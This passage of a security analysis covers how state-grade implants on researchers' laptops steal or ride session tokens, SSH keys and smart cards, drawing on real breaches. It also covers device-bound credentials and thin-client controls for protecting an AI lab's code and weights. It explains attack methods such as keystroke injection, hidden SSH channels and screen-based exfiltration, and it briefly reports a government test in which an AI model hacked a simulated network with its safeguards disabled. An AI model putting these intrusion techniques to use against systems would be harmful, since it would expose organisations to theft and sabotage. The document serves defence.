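- **Memory:** some clients wipe it when a session ends. Otherwise, the user can restart the laptop with quick boot disabled, or turn it off for ten minutes.
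- **Sleep and hibernation:** an administrator can disable both.

These steps mainly protect against someone who steals the laptop or gets physical access to it. Disk encryption does little against an implant on a running machine, because the operating system decrypts files for any program with permission to read them.

### The Australian advice on keyloggers and screen capture

The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends a "trusted operating environment" on the user's computer to counter both keyloggers and screen-capture malware. It also suggests disabling the Print Screen key to prevent screenshots. That may stop a careless or dishonest user, but an implant can capture the screen without the key.

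The agency recommends allowing only approved programs to run on the laptop, installing security updates and giving users standard accounts instead of administrator accounts. An organisation can also check a laptop's health before letting it connect, for example by confirming that its antivirus software is up to date, and quarantine it if it fails. These measures aim to keep the implant off the laptop. The health check is the weakest of them against a state-grade implant, which can falsify the results unless separate hardware verifies them.

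The agency also advises organisations to give remote users access only to the data they need. This limits the damage even when every protection on the laptop has failed. If the researcher's account cannot open a colleague's unreleased project from her laptop, an implant that only records her screen can capture only the parts of the project that someone sends her.

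## Stealing session tokens and using them from another machine

In the LastPass case, the attacker needed a stolen cookie as well as the master password to open the engineer's vault from another computer. With a copy of the researcher's session token, an attacker can connect to the same services from their own machine, with their own tools, even while her laptop is closed. The attacker also does less on the laptop, so antivirus software has less to detect.

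HTTP handles every request separately, so services issue a token that links each request to the record of a completed login. Helme (2026), in *We rolled out Device Bound Session Credentials to every Report URI login*, notes that even the strongest login produces only a simple string of characters.

If a thief sends the researcher's cookie from another country, the service looks up the session and finds that she completed a multi-factor login at nine o'clock. Unless it makes further checks, it treats the request as hers. Google's 2024 announcement *Fighting cookie theft using device bound sessions* notes that stolen cookies still work after antivirus software has removed the malware, so her company has to cancel the sessions on the server as well as clean the laptop.

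An attacker can steal session tokens with ordinary criminal malware and does not need a state-grade implant. Infostealers, which collect login data, also take browser cookies, and Zorz (2026) names Lumma, RedLine and Vidar as examples in *Vercel ties login sessions to devices, rolls out AI security reviews*. Google engineers Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger (2026) conclude in *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* that software alone cannot reliably prevent cookie theft on any operating system.

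### Tokens and keys on a developer's laptop

A single sign-on token gives access to many services, while a browser cookie usually gives access to only one, such as the company's wiki. With single sign-on, the user logs in to an identity provider, which then confirms her identity to other services. While that session lasts, she can usually open another service without logging in again, and so can someone who has stolen the token.

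Cloud credentials let command-line tools use rented computers without a browser. On Amazon Web Services (AWS), temporary credentials consist of an access key ID, a secret key and a session token. The tool signs each request with the secret key, so the key never crosses the network. But all three items are usually in a file or in memory on the laptop, and anyone who copies them can sign requests from another machine until they expire. AWS also has permanent keys, which keep working until someone disables them.

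An SSH key kept in an ordinary file can be stolen and used from another machine, like a session token, although the user has the key before she logs in. The server holds the public half of the key, and the laptop proves that it has the private half by signing data during login. A thief with the private key file can do this from any machine, possibly for years, until an administrator removes the public half from the server. A passphrase encrypts the file, but an implant can record the passphrase as the user types it.

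Attackers often steal several kinds of credentials at once. In *Bit ByBit*, the security company Elastic ran malware that other researchers had linked to North Korea. One script copied the macOS keychain, which stores passwords, and the folders where developers keep credentials for SSH, AWS, Google Cloud and Kubernetes, a system for running software on clusters of machines. If the AI researcher's laptop held cluster credentials, a thief might be able to launch jobs without using the thin client.

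### CircleCI's stolen single sign-on session

CircleCI automatically builds and tests its customers' software, and it stores many of their keys to do so. According to its incident report (CircleCI, 2023), malware infected an engineer's laptop on 16 December 2022. The company's antivirus software did not detect the malware, which stole the cookie for a single sign-on session that the engineer had opened with two-factor authentication. The attacker then impersonated the engineer from a remote location.

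The attacker appears to have explored CircleCI's systems on 19 December and copied customer data on 22 December, six days after the infection. The engineer's job included generating access tokens for production systems, so the attacker could reach databases of customers' tokens and keys. CircleCI had encrypted the data in storage, but the attacker extracted the encryption keys from a running process.

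A customer reported suspicious activity to CircleCI on 29 December 2022. By 4 January 2023, 13 days after the theft, CircleCI had worked out how the attacker got in. It shut down the engineer's access that day and withdrew production access from nearly all other employees. It then spent several days cancelling and replacing tokens. When it published its report, fewer than five customers had told it of break-ins to their other systems.

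The IP addresses that CircleCI published for the attacker include some belonging to data centres and a commercial VPN provider. A rule accepting production logins only from the company's network would probably have blocked logins from these addresses, although the attacker might then have routed the traffic through the infected laptop. CircleCI's remedies included an extra authentication step before production access, intended to help even if someone steals a single sign-on session again.

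### Safe{Wallet} and the Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, attackers stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* describes this as the largest cryptocurrency theft up to then. Several Bybit employees had to approve each transfer of this kind, using a platform called Safe{Wallet}. The attackers got in through one of Safe{Wallet}'s developers.

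In a statement quoted in The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025), Safe{Wallet} said the attackers compromised a developer's laptop and hijacked AWS session tokens to bypass multi-factor authentication. It attributed the attack to TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group. The developer, one of very few staff with higher access, had downloaded a software project on 4 February that posed as a stock investment simulator, probably because the attackers tricked him.

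According to Elastic, the attackers were using the developer's active tokens in Safe{Wallet}'s AWS environment by the next day. They tried to register their own multi-factor device, which would have helped them keep access without him, but AWS did not allow that change with the temporary tokens they had.

heise online's *Billion-dollar coup* reports that Safe{Wallet} required a new multi-factor login every 12 hours, so the attackers had to fit their activity around the developer's working hours. They nevertheless kept their access for about two weeks, presumably by copying new tokens after he logged in. A 12-hour limit does little if malware on the laptop can take the next token too.

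The attackers used their access to change the code of Safe{Wallet}'s web application. heise online dates the change to 17 February, while Elastic found the malicious code in an archived copy of the site from 19 February. The code targeted transactions from Bybit's wallet. On 21 February it altered the details of a transaction, which probably misled the Bybit employees into approving a transfer of about 400,000 ether to the attackers. The attackers then removed the code.

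Investigators found that the attackers had not directly compromised Bybit's own infrastructure. Requiring several approvals didn't help because every approver relied on the same falsified page. Confirmation on a separate display is meant to solve this problem. At an AI company, someone who stole a researcher's token could similarly alter training code that the researcher's colleagues then run.

### The breach of GitHub's internal repositories

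The code-hosting company GitHub had some of its own code stolen in May 2026. GitHub's *Investigation update* (2026) confirms that the incident involved a compromised employee device and a poisoned extension for VS Code, a code editor. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Security incident impacting GitHub internal repositories* (2026) identifies the extension as a maliciously modified version of Nx Console. GitHub detected the compromise on 18 May. It said the attacker's claim to have taken about 3,800 internal repositories was broadly consistent with its findings.

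GitHub did not say in its account whether the attacker copied tokens to another machine or downloaded the code from the employee's device, so the breach is weaker evidence about stolen tokens than the CircleCI and Safe{Wallet} cases. It does show that an editor extension can be enough to expose thousands of repositories. GitHub replaced its most important secrets on the day it detected the breach and the day after. It later replaced the key customers use to check that updates to one of its products are genuine.

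Other attackers that year did use stolen tokens. In October, *Gheist Attackers Stumble in Attempt to Abuse GitHub Tokens* (Mascellino, 2026) described a campaign that used stolen GitHub access tokens against more than 13,500 branches and repositories. The attackers tried to plant automated jobs that would steal more secrets.

An AI company that keeps its code off laptops should check whether those laptops hold tokens for its code hosting service. If the service accepts such a token from any IP address, a thief can download the repositories without going through the thin client.

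### How a device-bound token works

Shortening a token's lifetime gives limited protection. People won't log in every ten minutes, so the browser or application has to renew expired tokens in the background, usually with a second, longer-lived secret. If that secret is also a bearer token, the thief can steal it instead. A device-bound token prevents this by making renewal depend on a key that the thief can't copy.

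Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) do this for browser cookies. Google led the design, with help from Microsoft, and the web standards body W3C published a first draft in August 2025. Rubery, in *Device Bound Session Credentials now available on Windows*, describes the exchange between browser and service:

1. The user logs in as usual, and the service's reply asks the browser to register the session.
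2. The browser creates a key pair. The laptop's security chip protects the private key, and the browser sends the public key to the service.
3. The service stores the public key with the session and issues a short-lived cookie.
4. When the cookie is about to expire, the browser asks for a new one. The service can respond with a challenge, which the browser must sign with the private key.
5. The service checks the signature against the stored public key. If it matches, the service issues a new cookie. If not, it can refuse.

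The security chip is called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) on Windows laptops and the Secure Enclave on Macs. The user doesn't see any of this or have to approve it. Each session has its own key, so websites cannot use the keys to track someone from one site to another.

The short-lived cookie is still a bearer token, because the service requires a signature only to renew it. The lifetime the service sets therefore determines how long a stolen copy works.

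### Twelve hours against ten minutes

Suppose the researcher logs in at 09:00 and an implant copies her token at 10:04. The token is either a bearer token that lasts 12 hours or a bound cookie that the browser renews every ten minutes, starting on the hour. Assume the cookie's key is safe in the laptop's chip and nobody cancels the session on the server.

| What the implant does | Bearer token works elsewhere until | Bound cookie works elsewhere until |
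|---|---|---|
| Copies the token once, at 10:04 | 21:00 | 10:10 |
| Keeps sending new copies until IT takes the laptop offline at 12:00 | 21:00 | 12:10 at the latest |
| Keeps sending new copies until she shuts the laptop at 18:00 | 21:00 | 18:10 at the latest |

After a single theft, the attacker can use the bearer token for almost 11 hours and the bound cookie for six minutes. If thefts happened at random moments, the average time left would be six hours for the bearer token and five minutes for the bound cookie, a 72-fold difference. Binding the cookie is a large improvement against criminals who collect cookies in bulk and sell them days later.

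Binding helps much less if the implant stays on the laptop. The implant can forward each new cookie as the browser receives it, so the attacker can keep working from another machine for as long as the laptop is on and connected. The service may detect one session arriving from two addresses, but the attacker can avoid this by acting from the laptop itself. With binding, the attacker still loses access within ten minutes of losing the laptop. With the bearer token, the attacker would have nine hours of access left if IT took the laptop away at noon.

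### Malware that is already on the laptop

W3C's draft standard *Device Bound Session Credentials* (2025) states that the design "will not prevent temporary access to the browser session" while an attacker is on the device. The private key should stay in the chip, but any program running as the user can probably get the chip to sign challenges. W3C aims to force malware to act locally, where it expects defenders to detect and stop the malware more easily. That expectation is reasonable for common infostealers, but less so for a state-grade implant.

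The draft also warns about malware that is present when the session begins. An attacker who has already tampered with the browser can register a key that is outside the chip, or one in a chip of their own. The service then binds the session to the attacker's device, and the attacker can renew it from there without the researcher's laptop.

This is a serious weakness for her because she logs in every morning, so a laptop infected last week is already compromised when she registers each new session. The protection in the worked example therefore works only against an implant installed after she logs in, or one that can read cookies but cannot tamper with the browser. An attacker who controls the operating system can both read cookies and tamper with the browser.

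W3C says DBSC guarantees nothing about which device a session belongs to or what state that device is in. A company could get closer to such a guarantee if its IT department created the key before handing over the laptop and the service accepted only that key. Ackerman and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that Google was developing a way to bind sessions to existing trusted keys.

Single sign-on creates another gap, because most identity providers don't ask for a password if the user is already logged in. Malware that controls the laptop for a few minutes can therefore log in to another service and register a new session there with its own key, which it can then take to another machine. W3C's remedy is for the other service to accept only the key that the user registered for the identity provider's session before the infection. In April 2026 Google listed this too as work in progress.

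### Chrome's rollout in 2026

Google began gradually releasing DBSC in Chrome 145 on Windows and Chrome 147 on macOS, according to its *Chrome Enterprise and Education release notes* (2026). On 28 May it announced general availability on Windows. According to Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026), the feature is on by default for customers of Google Workspace, its office software, and administrators cannot turn it off, but they can monitor binding events in the audit logs.

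Mac users can't assume they have DBSC. In *Device Bound Session Credentials lands in Chrome on macOS*, Helme found in August that Chrome's source code leaves DBSC off by default on Macs, and that Google switches it on remotely for selected groups. His own Mac was in a comparison group for which Google had switched off the component that creates the keys. The macOS rollout was still under way in late September. By November the cloud platform Vercel was introducing DBSC for its own logins, and its chief technology officer said only Chrome on Mac and Windows supported it.

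Google reports a "significant reduction in session theft" for sessions that DBSC protects, but Ackerman and colleagues give no figure. The reduction might also shrink if more services adopted binding, since thieves can currently move on to accounts without it.

There is better data on how many sessions DBSC covers. Report URI, a website monitoring service, has offered DBSC at every login since 1 September 2026. About three weeks later, Helme reported that 67.7% of its active sessions were bound, while the rest still used ordinary cookies. The service's users are mostly security professionals and developers, so the share elsewhere may be quite different.

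Those unbound sessions exist because DBSC falls back to an ordinary cookie when the browser or laptop does not support it. That suits a public website that doesn't want to lock anyone out, but a company protecting its source code can issue supported laptops and refuse any session that has not registered a key. Otherwise, some of its staff will be using bearer tokens without knowing it.

### DPoP and Microsoft's token protection

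DBSC protects browser cookies, but many developer tools use OAuth tokens, which let an application act for a user. Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), defined in the internet standard RFC 9449, gives OAuth tokens similar protection. FIDO Alliance's *DBSC DPOP as complementary technologies to FIDO authentication* (2025) pairs DBSC with DPoP.

With DPoP, the application creates a key pair and the service ties the token to the public key. For every request, the application signs a short statement naming the address and the type of request. A stolen token fails immediately without the key, whereas a stolen DBSC cookie works until it expires. But RFC 9449 does not require the application to keep the key in hardware. If the key is in a file next to the token, an implant can copy both.

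Token protection, a setting in Microsoft's identity service Entra, ties the long-lived token from a user's sign-in to a registered device, so an attacker can't use a copy to obtain new access from another machine. It works with certain Microsoft services and desktop applications, mainly on Windows, and is not a general solution for browser sessions. Applications use the protected token to obtain shorter-lived ones, which may still be bearer tokens.

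Like DBSC, neither method stops an implant that makes its requests from the laptop itself.

### Remote desktop, SSH and cloud logins without binding

Support for binding is uneven across the tools that developers use to reach a remote environment.

| Login | What a thief can copy | Is binding available? |
|---|---|---|
| Remote desktop in a browser tab | Session cookie | Yes, if the service and the browser both support DBSC |
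| Microsoft's client for its virtual desktops | Sign-in token | Yes, through token protection on supported devices |
| Other remote desktop clients | The client's own token, or Windows login data | Depends on the product |
| SSH with an ordinary key file | Private key | No, unless the user moves to a key held in hardware |
| Cloud command-line tools | Temporary or permanent access keys | Often not by default |

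Remote desktop is the hardest case to generalise about because opening one virtual desktop may involve an identity provider, a gateway and the desktop itself, each with its own token. A vendor may bind only the identity provider's token to the laptop. Inside a company network, Windows Remote Desktop often relies on Kerberos tickets, which are login data that malware with high privileges can copy from memory unless Windows isolates them. A buyer should ask the vendor which tokens the client stores and whether each works on another machine.

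SSH is easier to fix because OpenSSH, the most widely used SSH software, has supported private keys on FIDO hardware keys since 2020. A thief who copies the files from the laptop can't log in without the physical key, which normally also requires a touch. Some organisations instead issue SSH certificates that expire after a few hours. These limit the damage from a theft, but if the matching private key is in a file, a thief can copy both and use them until the certificate expires.

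Cloud command-line tools lag behind browsers in binding sessions to a device. The AWS credentials in the Safe{Wallet} case were temporary and came from a multi-factor login, yet they worked for the attackers. In November 2026, Vercel was already binding browser sessions, but Zorz reports that it was still working on DPoP for its command-line tool.

Until those tools support binding, a company can give each laptop a certificate whose private key is in the security chip. It can then configure the jump host and the cloud accounts to accept connections only through a gateway that checks the certificate. The researcher's AWS credentials would then not work for someone connecting directly from another machine. The rule has to cover every route to the company's systems, including the cloud provider's public interface, because a thief can use any route that still accepts the token alone.

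## Acting inside the user's live session

In live session hijacking, an implant on the laptop waits until the researcher has logged in and then sends commands through the session she opened. A gateway that checks the laptop's certificate doesn't prevent this, although it does stop a thief who has only copied her token.

The US non-profit MITRE keeps a public catalogue of attack techniques. MITRE's *Remote Service Session Hijacking* (2020) defines the technique as taking over an existing session rather than creating a new one with valid account details. The definition also covers an attacker on a server taking over sessions that other people have open there. The attack is simpler on a compromised laptop because the implant already controls the user's device.

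Hijacking a session gives the attacker more than recording it, because an implant acting in the user's session can open any file her account can read, change training code and launch jobs on the cluster in her name.

If a user logs in at 9:00 and touches her hardware key, and an attacker sends one command at 11:20, the results of the company's checks depend on where the command comes from.

| Check | Copied token on another machine | Command from her laptop |
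|---|---|---|
| Network address | Unfamiliar, unless the attacker routes traffic through the laptop | Her usual one |
| Device certificate | Missing | Present |
| Device-bound token | Stops working when the short-lived copy expires | Renews as normal |
| Hardware key | No new touch needed until the session ends | No new touch needed until the session ends |
| Device health report | Missing, or from another device | Normal, if the implant can falsify it |

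When an attacker sends a command from the user's laptop, every check gives the same result as if the user had typed it. Companies that bind tokens to devices should therefore expect more of these attacks, because attackers who can no longer use a stolen token elsewhere are left with acting inside the live session.

### Typing into a remote desktop

The most direct method is to generate keystrokes and mouse clicks, which the thin client sends on as it does the user's own.

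Ripka (2022), in *Privileged Access Management for Remote Work*, demonstrated this against Windows Remote Desktop. He started with an infected Windows computer whose user had a session open to a server. He used a module for a common open-source security testing tool to type into that session, which gave him a second attacker session running on the server itself. The method works even if an administrator has turned off clipboard and file sharing between the two machines, the obvious ways to copy malware across.

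Turning off clipboard sharing is still worth doing, but a program can type anything a person can, and the company can't turn off the keyboard.

Ripka's demonstration is only a proof of concept. He gives no success rate and doesn't test whether a security team would have noticed the attack. His tool also had to bring the remote desktop to the front, in view of anyone looking at the screen, because generated keystrokes go to whichever window is in front. Ripka says that Citrix, SSH and other remote sessions face the same risk, which is plausible because they all accept keyboard input, but he showed it only for Remote Desktop.

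He recommends separate devices for administration and everyday work, or a minimal, hardened computer that runs each in its own virtual machine. He also recommends blocking internet access from the remote server, so that malware there can't contact the attacker. Blocking access should have prevented the second session in his demonstration, but an implant on the laptop could still type more commands and read the results off the screen, because the thin client's own connection carries both.

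### Extra channels and the CIA's SSH tools

An implant can sometimes act in a live session without using the visible window. One SSH connection can carry several channels at once, such as two command lines and a file transfer, so developers don't have to log in again for each. The server checks the login when the connection opens and normally accepts later channels without another check. An implant that controls the SSH client can therefore open its own channel without anything appearing in the researcher's terminal. Remote desktop software also has extra channels, for the clipboard, drives and printers.

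Many developers also run an SSH agent, a program that keeps their unlocked keys in memory so that they type each passphrase only once. An attacker who can reach the agent can use those keys to get into other systems. MITRE considers SSH hijacking "likely trivial" for an attacker with root access (full administrative control). It advises users to avoid agents unless they can protect them properly, and to turn off agent forwarding, which lets a remote machine use the laptop's agent. Turning off forwarding mainly protects against a compromised server.

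Some evidence suggests that a state service has worked inside SSH clients. In July 2017 WikiLeaks published manuals for two tools, BothanSpy and Gyrfalcon, that it attributed to the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). Kovacs reports in *CIA Tools for Stealing SSH Credentials Exposed by WikiLeaks* that the BothanSpy manual, dated March 2015, describes stealing login details from active sessions in Xshell, an SSH client for Windows. The Gyrfalcon manual, dated November 2013, describes a tool that runs inside OpenSSH on Linux and collects session traffic, user names and passwords.

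BothanSpy and Gyrfalcon both required the attacker to have compromised the user's computer first, and Gyrfalcon also required root access. Gyrfalcon read the data before the SSH client encrypted it and after the client decrypted it. Neither tool broke SSH's encryption or needed a previously unknown software flaw, according to *BothanSpy & Gyrfalcon*, an analysis published by the company SSH Communications Security.

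The analysis found it completely plausible that the tools were genuine but could not confirm it. The wider leak, known as Vault 7, seems to be real. Schneier on Security's *Theft of CIA's "Vault Seven" Hacking Tools Due to Its Own Lousy Security* cites a Washington Post report on the CIA's internal inquiry into the breach, which US officials called the biggest unauthorised disclosure of classified information in the agency's history.

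According to the manuals, these tools stole credentials and recorded traffic but did not send commands of their own, so they are only indirect evidence of live session hijacking. But a tool already running inside the SSH client is well placed to send commands, and a state service could probably add that ability without much difficulty. According to the analysis, a programmer could write Gyrfalcon's interception code in an estimated few hours to a few days, and the tool was surprisingly easy to detect. The manuals are more than ten years old, so defenders can't assume that current tools are as easy to detect.

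### Sykipot and the smart card in the reader

A smart card stores a private key in a chip and signs login challenges after the user enters a PIN. An implant can't copy the key, but it can record the PIN and use the card to sign whenever the card is in the reader. This creates a new session instead of taking over an existing one, but the result for the remote system is much the same, because the login comes from the user's own computer and uses her own card.

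Attackers built this into Sykipot, malware they had used since about 2007, mainly against targets in the United States. The main technical account is *Sykipot variant hijacks DOD and Windows smart cards*, which AlienVault (later AT&T Cybersecurity) published in January 2012. The variant worked with ActivClient, a program the US Department of Defense used for its staff smart cards.

The attackers emailed their targets a PDF that exploited a previously unknown flaw in Adobe software. Once installed, the malware recorded the smart card's PIN and listed the certificates on the computer, including any from an inserted card. The attackers could then send it an extra module written to log in to a particular protected system with the card and the stolen PIN.

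AlienVault found this variant in dozens of attack samples from the previous year. It traced the attacks to servers in China and thought the attackers wanted information from the defence sector. That makes a state service a likely suspect, although a server's location doesn't prove who was using it. AlienVault analysed the malware rather than a victim's network, so its account shows what Sykipot could do but not what the attackers took. Chong (2012) later published a separate study of the same variant, *Detailed Analysis Of Sykipot (Smartcard Proxy Variant)*.

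A year earlier, Security Magazine had covered a report by the security company Mandiant on what it called a smart card proxy. In that version, the attackers logged in to a protected server, passed the server's request for proof to the victim's infected PC, and returned the card's answer. A January 2012 message on Apple's Fed-Talk mailing list described the weakness as a general attack on all smart card systems, and as one that had been in the open literature since at least 1996.

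MITRE's *Multi-Factor Authentication Interception* (2017) lists only one mitigation, removing smart cards when they are not in use. This gives an implant less time to use the card, but it doesn't help while the user is working with the card inserted. A hardware key that requires a touch for every login is a better defence against Sykipot's method. An attacker would have to trick the user into touching it or use the session she already has open.

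### UNC4899's move from a workstation into the cloud

In 2025, attackers moved from a developer's workstation into a cryptocurrency organisation's cloud systems and stole several million dollars. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) attributes the theft, with moderate confidence, to UNC4899, a North Korean state-sponsored group.

The attackers pretended to invite the developer to work on an open-source project and persuaded them to download an archive. The developer saved it to a personal device, then sent it to their work computer over AirDrop, Apple's short-range file sharing. When the developer worked with the files in a code editor with an AI assistant, malicious code in the archive ran and gave the attackers access to the workstation.

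From there the attackers entered the organisation's Google Cloud environment, "likely piggybacking on authenticated sessions" and using credentials they found on the machine. Google Cloud did not establish how much they did through the developer's open sessions and how much with copied credentials. This is still the closest documented case to what an AI company has to fear, because the attackers started on one developer's computer and reached the systems that ran the business.

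The attackers found a bastion host and changed its multi-factor login setting to get in. The developer's access was apparently enough to make this change. The attackers then altered the organisation's Kubernetes configuration so that new workloads would download a backdoor as they started. They also obtained the token of a powerful automated account and used it to get a database password. With that password, they reset the login details of several valuable customer accounts and withdrew the money.

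Once the backdoors were running in the cloud, the attackers no longer needed the developer's workstation, so cleaning or replacing it then would not have locked the attackers out. An AI company that finds an implant on a researcher's laptop should therefore also check everything her account could have changed in the remote environment.

Google Cloud says one of its products can keep an infected company laptop out of sensitive systems by checking the device's health. Like other health checks, this is a weak defence against a state-grade implant.

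### Working within the user's hours

Live session hijacking works only while the laptop is on and connected and the user has a session open. An attacker with a bearer token avoids these constraints.

If the researcher uses the thin client six hours a day, 20 days a month, her session is open for 120 of the 720 hours in a 30-day month. Being limited to those hours is inconvenient for an attacker who needs to act the same night, but much less so for a state service. An operation rated OC4 on RAND's scale can last a year, during which her session would be open for 1,440 hours. As in the UNC4899 case, the attacker may need only enough of that time to set up access that doesn't depend on her laptop.

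Virtual desktops that the server deletes after each session make it harder for an attacker to keep access, because a backdoor on the desktop disappears when the user logs out. Changes the attacker made elsewhere remain, such as an edit to shared training code or a new rule on the jump host.

Ending idle sessions only partly helps, because the remote machine counts injected keystrokes as activity. A limit on the total length of a session is more reliable, because injected keystrokes can't extend it. But the implant can act again when the researcher next logs in.

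The restricted hours also help hide the attacker. AT&T Cybersecurity pointed out that Sykipot could use a smart card only while its owner was at the workstation, which made the misuse harder to distinguish from the owner's normal work.

Working those hours takes staff, which a state service has, but automation may reduce the need for them. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) describes the results in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute. The institute reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra compromised a simulated, hardened company network in every run without human help, at a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours. The institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security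 team was responding, the network had no real users or cloud systems, and a setup error gave the model internal access at the start, though no login credentials.

### What the user might notice

If an implant types into the remote desktop, the researcher might see a window open by itself or text appear that she didn't type. She might report it, and after an investigation the attacker could lose both the access and the implant, which may have been expensive to develop.

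MITRE notes that a user typically gets a notification when someone else tries to take over their remote desktop session. This warning helps when the attacker connects from elsewhere, but an implant on the user's laptop can avoid triggering it because her own thin client stays connected throughout.

How much the user sees depends on the attacker's method. Ripka's demonstration was visible because it used the ordinary window, but a second SSH channel has no window. An implant that controls the operating system can also change what the laptop displays. The risk of being seen should therefore deter an attacker with basic tools more than a state service, which can choose a less visible method or wait until the user leaves the desk with the session unlocked.

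The implant has less control over what happens afterwards. The user may find a file she doesn't remember editing or a job in the queue that she didn't launch, though researchers who launch dozens of jobs a day could easily overlook one more. A colleague reviewing her code may also ask about a change she never made. He is the better safeguard because he reviews the change on a different computer, where the implant on her laptop can't alter what he sees.

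### Commands in the company's logs

Unlike recording, sending commands leaves traces in the remote environment. The development machine, the jump host and the cluster can each log what the researcher's account does, and an implant on her laptop doesn't control those logs. For a state service that wants to stay hidden, this is probably the most serious drawback.

The logs are hard to interpret because the implant's commands are recorded under the user's account. MITRE's detection advice for session hijacking includes looking for commands without a matching login. This can expose an attacker who takes over a session on a server, but not an implant on the laptop, because the user's genuine login matches the implant's commands. For hijacked SSH agents, MITRE suggests watching for unusual access to the agent, but an implant on the laptop may be able to falsify that evidence.

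Logs also differ in how much they record. A command-line session can leave a clear list of commands, while a remote desktop log may show only that a session was open from nine to five. Investigators might then need a screen recording to learn which files someone opened.

Attackers may also delete the logs. Google Cloud reports that sophisticated state-sponsored groups and nearly all major ransomware gangs tamper with evidence, including by deleting logs and snapshots (saved copies of a machine's state). An attacker in the researcher's session can do this only if her account has permission or the attacker gains it. A company should therefore send its logs to a system that neither she nor the administrators of her development machine can alter. Google Cloud also recommends requiring a second person's approval to clear logs.

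Even complete logs deter an attacker only if someone is likely to act on them in time, because thieves who expect to be gone within days can tolerate discovery. In the UNC4899 case, the attackers changed the bastion host's login setting and reset the credentials of several customer accounts. Both actions were conspicuous, but the attackers still got away with the money. Google Cloud now recommends an alert for changes to the login setting.

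The same is true of a state service that wants only one training method. A service that hopes to follow the company's research for years has more to lose, so it would have reason to mostly record and rarely send commands.

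## What a thin client still protects once the laptop is compromised

Even when an implant can record the researcher's screen and type into her session, a thin client still protects model weights well and source code to some extent. It does very little to protect research ideas or the integrity of her code and jobs.

How much a thin client protects also depends on which connections the company leaves open between the laptop and the remote session. Most remote desktop products can share a clipboard, transfer files, and make the laptop's drives and printers available in the session. Each of these lets data leave the remote environment without passing through the screen.

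The table compares three set-ups, all with the weights on servers. In the first row, a thief has only the switched-off laptop, and in the other two, a state-grade implant is running on it.

| Asset | Code on the laptop | Thin client, sharing on | Thin client, sharing off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files at rest | All local code, behind disk encryption | Files she copied out, and traces of sessions | Traces of sessions |
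| Model weights | Protected by server controls | Protected by server controls, but quick to copy if those fail | Protected by server controls, and slower to copy if those fail |
| Source code | Full copy within seconds | Everything she can open, at network speed | Everything she can open, at the speed of the screen |
| Research ideas | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed once she opens them |
| Credentials | Passwords, tokens and key files | Passwords, session token and any key her account can read | The same |
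| Integrity of code and jobs | Implant can alter her code before she submits it | Implant can act as her | Implant can act as her |

### Lost and seized laptops

The UK government's *BYOD Guidance*, which covers staff who work on their own devices, advises employers to display information on the device instead of storing it there. This leaves less data that someone who finds or steals the device can easily reach.

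This protection matters most for people who travel. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that countries often use airport security inspections as a pretext to access people's devices, and that capable attackers can access laptops left in hotel rooms. If officials keep the researcher's laptop, they might recover old screen images and a session token, which the company can cancel. If her code were on the laptop, only disk encryption would protect it, and the officials might pressure her to unlock the disk. If they return the laptop with an implant, the attack can begin the next time she logs in.

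Laptops often hold more than the company intends. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list local copies of code and notebooks, email attachments, chat logs and drafts of conference talks among the places research ends up. A thin client for the development machine does not protect any of these. If the developer uses an ordinary chat application outside the session, colleagues' messages about the code may also be on the laptop.

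### Copying code through the screen

With sharing off, an implant has to display a file, capture the screen and move to the next page. If each screen shows 5,000 characters and the implant turns the page every 2 seconds, it copies 2,500 characters a second. Most code uses one byte per character, so that is 9 MB an hour.

The next table compares this with two faster routes. The times are for nonstop copying of 2 MB of code (about 50,000 lines of 40 characters) and 1 TB of model weights (500 billion weights at 2 bytes each).

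| Route | Speed | 2 MB of code | 1 TB of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable text on the screen | 2.5 kB per second | 13 minutes | 12.7 years |
| Data drawn as dense patterns, over 5 Mbit/s | 625 kB per second | 3 seconds | 18.5 days |
| File transfer over 50 Mbit/s | 6.25 MB per second | 0.3 seconds | 44 hours |

File transfer is 2,500 times as fast as reading text from the screen. It also gives the attacker exact copies, with no misread characters.

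The 12.7 years would become about 77 years if the implant could work only during the 120 hours a month when the researcher has a session open. But this figure assumes readable text, and a display can carry data faster than that. A program on the remote machine could draw data as dense patterns, like QR codes, for the implant to decode. The connection speed would then set the limit. Remote desktop software compresses its pictures, so the real rate would probably be lower than in the table, but a company can't count on years of delay if the attacker can run programs on the development machine.

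SSH slows the attacker even less, because the remote machine sends text rather than images of text. An implant in the SSH client can have the server print a file and receive it as fast as the connection allows, even if SSH file transfer is turned off. A company that wants to slow copying has to put the command line inside a remote desktop or cap the data rate at the jump host. The cap works even if the jump host can't decrypt the traffic.

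Slowing the copying helps the company only if it detects the attacker in time. An implant reading text could copy 54 MB in a six-hour day and about 13 GB in a year of the researcher's sessions. The year's total is more than 6,000 times the size of the 2 MB project but only 1.3% of the weights. A patient state service can therefore take all the code her account can open. To do so, it has to open many files in her name, which gives the company more chances to notice than a single transfer would. An implant that only records what she opens avoids this risk but copies less.

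### Turning off the clipboard and file transfer

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, to match the attacker capacities OC1 to OC5. At ISL3 they expect a company to limit or block screen capture, printing, and copying from the clipboard to unmanaged applications or devices, and to authorise and monitor any exceptions. ISL3 is meant to stop criminal groups and insiders, so these restrictions are only a starting point against a state service.

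The remote machine or the gateway has to enforce restrictions on clipboard and file sharing. If only the software on the laptop enforces them, an implant that controls that software can turn sharing back on. If the remote machine blocks outgoing clipboard contents or files, the implant can't lift the block without first gaining administrative control of that machine.

Developers will notice the loss of the clipboard because they constantly paste commands, error messages and documentation. Some products let an administrator allow pasting into the session but block copying out of it, which is a sensible compromise for preventing theft. Pasting in gives the implant an easier way to put its own code into the session, but the implant could type that code anyway. A total clipboard ban may also lead staff to email files to themselves, which would be worse for the company than a monitored exception.

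### Model weights and the code that runs beside them

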